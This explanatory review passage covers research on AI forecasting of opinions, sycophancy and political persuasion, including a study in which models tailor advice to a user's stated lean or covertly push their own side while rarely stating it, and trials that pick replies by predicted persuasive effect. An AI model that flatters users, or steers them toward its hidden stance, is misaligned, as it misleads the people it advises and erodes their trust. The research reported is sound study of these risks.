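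Forecasts of behaviour are the easiest to apply to contested questions, because they require only a count of what the model does, not a correct answer. Jones and colleagues' method could test a model on a thousand conversations and estimate how likely it is to take a side on abortion in the most extreme of a million. Activation forecasts could be trained to predict which side the model will take, or whether it will refuse. Nobody seems to have tried either method on contested questions. Both would show a developer how the model is likely to behave, but the developer would still have to decide whether it should take sides.

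## Using predicted opinions to persuade or flatter

Inferring a person's opinion, predicting what would change it, and acting on that prediction are three separate steps. Suppose a man asks a chatbot about a housing development planned near his home. The chatbot might infer from his age and address that he opposes it, then predict that a new bus route would win him over and a lecture about rents wouldn't. It might then bring up the bus route, or simply agree with him. A system can be good at one step and bad at another, and the evidence for each comes from different experiments.

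Evidence for the first step is mixed. The best simulators predict polls much better than guessing, but giving them background facts about a person only slightly improves their predictions of that person's answers. This weakness often doesn't matter in conversation, because people say what they think.

### Flattery after the user has stated a view

Sycophancy means adapting an answer to what the user seems to believe or want to hear. A model doesn't need to predict the user's view if the user has already stated it, as in the experiment Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) describe in *Advising or Convincing?* They asked six models 220 contested questions. Fifty were about public policy, and the rest covered moral dilemmas, social conventions, software choices and how far to trust AI.

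For each question, the researchers made the model choose between two opposing stances six times and treated the stance it chose more often as its own. In new conversations, they then asked the model to argue for a given stance, to help a user think through somebody else's question, or to advise a user on a decision of their own. In the last two cases, the user mentioned leaning one way, and the researchers repeated the request with the user leaning the other way.

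Two other models scored each reply from −4 to +4, with positive scores for replies that favoured the model's own side. Let $s_{\text{with}}$ be the score when the user leans toward that side and $s_{\text{against}}$ the score when the user leans away from it. Then

$$m = \frac{s_{\text{with}} + s_{\text{against}}}{2}, \qquad d = \frac{s_{\text{with}} - s_{\text{against}}}{2}$$

measure the influence of the model's own side ($m$) and of the user's lean ($d$). Suppose a model's own side is to keep the penny. If its advice scores +3 for a user who wants to keep the penny and +1 for a user who wants to abolish it, $m$ is 2 and $d$ is 1. A perfect flatterer would score +4 and −4, which gives an $m$ of 0 and a $d$ of 4.

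When the request was to argue for a stance, all six models did so at almost full strength, with an average $d$ of 3.87 and an $m$ near zero. When the user wanted help with a policy question, the models behaved very differently:

| Model | Response to the user's lean on public policy | Critical replies that state the model's own view, all subjects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Mostly follows it | 9% |
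| Qwen3.8-27B | Mostly follows it | 8% |
| Ministral 14B | Mostly follows it | 6% |
| Grok 4.6 | Pushes its own side | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Gives no verdict in about 88% of replies | 42% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | Gives no verdict in about 88% of replies | 0% |

Muse and Sonnet, the two models that usually gave no verdict, also differed in how often they took a strong position when forced to choose. Muse did so on 73% of the policy questions and Sonnet on only 4%, so Muse had far more strong positions to leave out of its usual answers.

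Forecasting skill can't explain these differences, because the prompt included the user's lean and every model had shown it could argue for either side. Pradhan and colleagues conclude that training determines how a model responds. They didn't compare versions of the same model before and after training, so their experiment can't identify which part of the training matters. But Mytsyk and colleagues found that further training could make a model change its answers less often to suit the user.

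For the three models whose weights are public, the researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to tell whether the stance in a prompt agreed with the model's own side. On policy questions, Ministral followed the user's lean almost perfectly, but the probe still identified Ministral's own side with 88% accuracy, compared with a baseline of 53%. Ministral's activations therefore contained information about its own side, even though its advice showed almost none of it.

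To test whether this information affects the advice, Pradhan and colleagues pushed the models' activations in the direction that separates disagreement from agreement. Qwen's average score went from 1.29 in favour of its own side to 1.76 against it. Ministral's advice also reversed, though about half of its replies were garbled at full strength. Muse's advice barely moved. A random push of the same size had no such effect, and the original push changed almost nothing when the models were told which stance to argue. Pradhan and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may partly track the general assistant character instead of a view on the question.

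The models criticised the user's position one-sidedly in 46% of replies when the user leaned against the model's side, compared with 16% when the user leaned toward it. In 85% of the critical replies, the model didn't state its own view. These results are a fair reason for concern, although a forced choice produces a "side" even for a model with hardly any preference, and the study used only one wording for each kind of request. The models also pushed their own side more than four times as hard on moral dilemmas as on public policy, so testing only for political bias would miss much of the effect.

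Inferring users' opinions could matter more when a chatbot stores information about them. Grisold and Schneider (2026), in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, cite research in which personalisation made models agree with users more, especially when the models had a stored profile. The models may have inferred users' opinions and catered to them, or having a profile might just make a model friendlier. Giving the model another person's profile would help separate the two explanations.

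### Predicting what will change minds

Predicting the effect of a message is harder than predicting opinion, because the forecaster has to know how people will respond to something new. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, is the best-known test. It collected 70 experiments in which representative samples of Americans had read different texts before answering the same questions. GPT-4 simulated Americans' answers in each condition, and the difference between conditions gave the predicted effect. Across 476 effects, the predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real ones, which equalled or beat human forecasters.

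The later journal version, *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The correlation between predicted and actual effects stayed high for experiments that were unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so recall isn't the main explanation. But the predictions overstated the size of the effects. If three messages raise support by 1, 2 and 4 points and a model predicts 3, 6 and 12, the correlation is 1. A campaign could use those predictions to choose the best message, but it would expect three times the gain in support that it would get.

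Correlations were lower in a second collection of 15 megastudies with 606 effects, though comparable to those of pooled experts. A megastudy compares many treatments at once, often with the same goal, which is closer to what a campaign does when it chooses between messages. For field experiments, which measure behaviour outside a survey, *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025) reports 78% accuracy, with weaker results where ethnicity or social norms mattered.

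A conversation is harder to predict than a single text because each message depends on the reply before it. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 try to change people's minds in conversation, and asked them to rate their agreement with a statement after each of its messages. About half of the participants hardly changed their ratings, while the rest changed theirs a lot at first and then went partway back.

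Language models told to play the person being persuaded didn't reproduce this pattern. Another model, acting as judge, gave their conversations 64.7 out of 100 for human likeness, compared with 80.0 for real ones. Moore and colleagues then built a simulated person with explicit probabilities for several related beliefs, and used a formula to update them after each message. It scored 81.3, higher than real people did, which shows that the judge measured resemblance and not accuracy.

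The choice of simulated person also changed which persuaders looked best. A company that trained a chatbot to persuade simulated people might therefore teach it tricks that work only on the simulator.

### Trials with real people

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Gallotti and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial most often cited as proof that personal information makes AI more persuasive. In the trial, 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents, human and AI, received basic facts about the participant, which Gizmodo's *AI Gets Really Good at Debating When It Knows Who You Are* lists as gender, age, education, employment, ethnicity and political affiliation.

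When GPT-4 had these facts, participants had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent after the debate than when they debated a human. GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time when the two were not equally persuasive. Gizmodo reported this as "64.4% more persuasive", which is a much stronger claim, since two equally good debaters would each win 50% of the time.

*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of the paper with 820 participants, also reports that GPT-4 without personal facts raised the odds by 21.3%, which could be due to chance. Dividing the result with personal facts by this one suggests that the facts multiplied GPT-4's odds by about 1.5. A rough calculation from the published uncertainties gives a 95% interval from 1.04 to 2.2, so the benefit could be anywhere from negligible to large.

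A far larger trial found a small benefit from personalisation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models talk with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. They personalised some conversations by giving the model the person's initial opinion and reasons, and others by training the model on conversations that came with nine further facts, such as the person's age and party. Personalisation added 0.43 percentage points of opinion change on average, about 5% of the 9.4-point average effect of a conversation, and never added more than one point.

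The two trials used different formats and measures, so they don't contradict each other outright, but the larger one covers many more issues and gives a much more precise estimate. Personal data may add little to a conversation in which people explain their views anyway. A smaller study, *Tailored Truths* (2025), found that personalised debates were less persuasive than static written arguments, while debates that combined personalisation with statistics were the most persuasive.

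Information had a larger effect. In the 2025 trial, telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then compared AI with people who are unusually good at persuasion. Across four experiments, they collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the three that measured opinions, AI beat every group of human persuaders:

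| Human persuaders | Opinion change they caused | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters chose the issues and could win up to £1,000. Many of them later practised against the AI that had beaten them, but their one-point improvement could have been due to chance. The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a debater, which cut its claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

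This suggests that the AI won by supplying more material, not by understanding its listeners better. The number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in effect between groups of conversations, while the number of *accurate* claims accounted for 75%. Listeners could hardly tell which claims were false. However, the restriction also cut the number of words and gave people more time to think. Nobody measured how well the AI predicted its listeners' opinions.

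When the researchers contacted 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4.

### Changing opinions and changing behaviour

Campaigns usually want people to act, and a forecast of people's opinions may be a poor guide to what they will do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask 14,779 British adults to support real petitions. Conversations with the models raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

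The versions that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between opinion change and signatures was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second. With so few versions, a moderately strong correlation is still possible, since the 95% interval for the first figure runs from about −0.5 to 0.5. But other results also suggest that the link is weak. Facts about the issue were among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

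A campaign that wants signatures therefore benefits from the first of the three steps, knowing who already agrees with it. It has less need to predict what would change an opponent's mind.

In the fourth experiment of the study with expert persuaders, AI also raised more money for charity than professional canvassers. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

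All these trials paid people to take part, whereas a campaign would first have to get voters to talk to its chatbot. The results therefore show what AI can do with willing listeners, which most advertisers don't have. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) also criticises earlier trials for not comparing AI directly with real campaign advertising.

### Whether better forecasts cause more persuasion

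Another part of the 2025 trial comes closest to a causal test. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's opinion. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies, and the predictor chose the one with the largest predicted effect.

This made open models 2.32 points more persuasive. The smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, rose from about 6 points to 9, which made it as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.63 points on average, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar to give much choice. Training the open models only to imitate persuasive conversations produced no clear gain.

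Part of the gain could have come from choosing replies with more factual claims. Open models made 1.15 more claims per conversation when the predictor chose their replies. Elsewhere in the trial, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. If that relationship is causal, the extra claims explain about 0.35 points of the 2.32-point gain, and the rest must have come from other differences in the chosen replies. The share of claims that were accurate also fell by 2.2 percentage points.

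Acting on predictions of opinion *change* does cause more persuasion, but this doesn't show that better forecasts of opinion would. The predictor never had to estimate how a population would split on a question, and nobody tested whether it could. The nearest evidence on whether better forecasts help comes from personalisation, because information about a person should make their opinions easier to infer. Personalisation increased persuasion by less than half a point.

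A direct test would give one persuading model several predictors with known accuracy at forecasting polls and at forecasting opinion change. Each predictor would choose among the same candidate replies. If persuasion rose with accuracy at forecasting opinion change but not with accuracy at forecasting polls, progress on the benchmarks in most of this literature would give little reason to worry about manipulation. No published study appears to have run this test.

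Grisold and Schneider ran 50,000 simulated group discussions and found that a chatbot with a profile of each person had more influence when it took a side. But language models played all the people, and Moore and colleagues have shown that models told to play people don't change their stated opinions as people do. Computer simulations therefore can't settle whether such profiles make a chatbot more persuasive to real people.

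### Testing messages on simulated voters

Campaigns have long tested slogans on small groups of voters, and using simulated voters isn't in itself more manipulative. A candidate who learns that a leaflet is confusing can rewrite it, which also helps the reader. Simulation could also help candidates who can't afford research. Harvard's Ash Center argues that an AI can predict the answers of very specific groups, such as retired married men in rural Illinois who lost a job in the last recession, often as well as a human political expert can. But simulators have made some of their largest errors on groups that narrow.

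The safest approach combines predictions with a real experiment. van Loon and Kanopka (2026) derive ways to do this that reduce random error without introducing bias. The simplest version of the idea estimates average support among people who see a message as

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - f_i)$$

The first term is the average predicted answer, $f$, for a large number $N$ of people. The second term corrects that average by the mean difference between the real answers, $y$, and the predicted answers for the $n$ people who took part. If the model predicts that a message will raise support by 8 points, but comparison with the real participants shows that it overstates such effects by 5 points, the corrected estimate is 3 points.

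The saving depends on how well the model predicts individuals. If predictions and real answers have a correlation of $\rho$, the best weighting reduces the number of participants needed by at most a fraction $\rho^2$. That is 4% at a correlation of 0.2, about what Peng and colleagues found for digital twins, and 36% at 0.6. The method protects a campaign from the model's errors, but today's simulators would often save it little money.

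Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026), in *Fake Plastic Voters*, offer rules for when political parties can use simulated focus groups. A focus group is a small discussion that researchers set up to learn how people react to a topic. The rules depend on the purpose of the group, the damage that a wrong result would do, and how closely the simulation rests on data from real voters:

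| Purpose | Stakes | Minimum that Novelli and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing messages | Internal brainstorming | Simulated voters, even without data on real people |
| Comparing messages | Reversible campaign decisions | Simulated voters based on real data, preferably checked with people |
| Comparing messages | Paid advertising or targeting | Simulation checked with people, then a human group or experiment before use |
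| Learning how voters form their views | Any | Focus groups of real people |

The last rule is the strictest. Novelli and colleagues argue that people in a real group form their opinions by reacting to one another, and that simulated participants agree too readily, drift out of character and leave out minority views. The rules are based on a review of other research, not on a test of whether parties that follow them make better decisions. Still, they fit the experimental evidence fairly well, since models are better at ranking messages than at predicting how large an effect will be or how a conversation will go.

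*Marginal Moments*, from the polling company Ipsos, describes AI personas that followed a British general election campaign. After seeing local candidates' statements, four out of five personas switched to a candidate from a different party. Real voters very rarely switch so easily, and a party that believed the result would spend far too much on candidate statements. Ipsos recommends the personas mainly for early creative work.

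Simulated voters' answers can also mislead because they sound sensible. In *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (2026), the campaign practitioner Allen Porter imagines a manager who, on the morning after a debate, asks a model what undecided voters think. The answer may be right, but "no voter actually gave it". Porter cites a comparison with a major American election survey in which 48% of the relationships estimated from simulated answers differed significantly from those in the human data. Nearly a third of the relationships that differed pointed in the opposite direction.

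### Politicians who answer to a simulated public

In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Karpas (2026) interviewed Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies how campaigns use technology. She fears that leaders will ask AI what the public thinks and then repeat the answer to the public, which would put something artificial at the core of political debate. Leaders influence which issues people think about, so a mistaken forecast could become partly true.

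Stromer-Galley accepts that polls and focus groups never captured public opinion perfectly. For a local candidate with no money for a poll, a forecast as informative as a few dozen interviews may well be better than a consultant's hunch. Simulation compares less well when it replaces a poll the campaign could have afforded. If a town turns against a project, people can tell a pollster the same week. A simulator trained last year won't reflect the change unless somebody gives it new data, so voters lose one way to correct a politician who has misunderstood them.

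Cheap simulation also makes it easier to do what Novelli and colleagues call "results shopping", in which a faction within a party runs simulations until one supports its position. This could happen easily, since Huang and Lee moved a forecast noticeably just by describing people's income differently. A party can limit the problem by fixing the prompts in advance and letting all sides see the raw results. Novelli and colleagues also expect parties that rely on simulation to lose the skill of interpreting real conversations, which they would need most in a crisis.

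Competition between parties wouldn't necessarily expose the errors, because models from different companies tend to make the same ones. Rival parties could buy separate simulations and still misjudge the same voters in the same direction.
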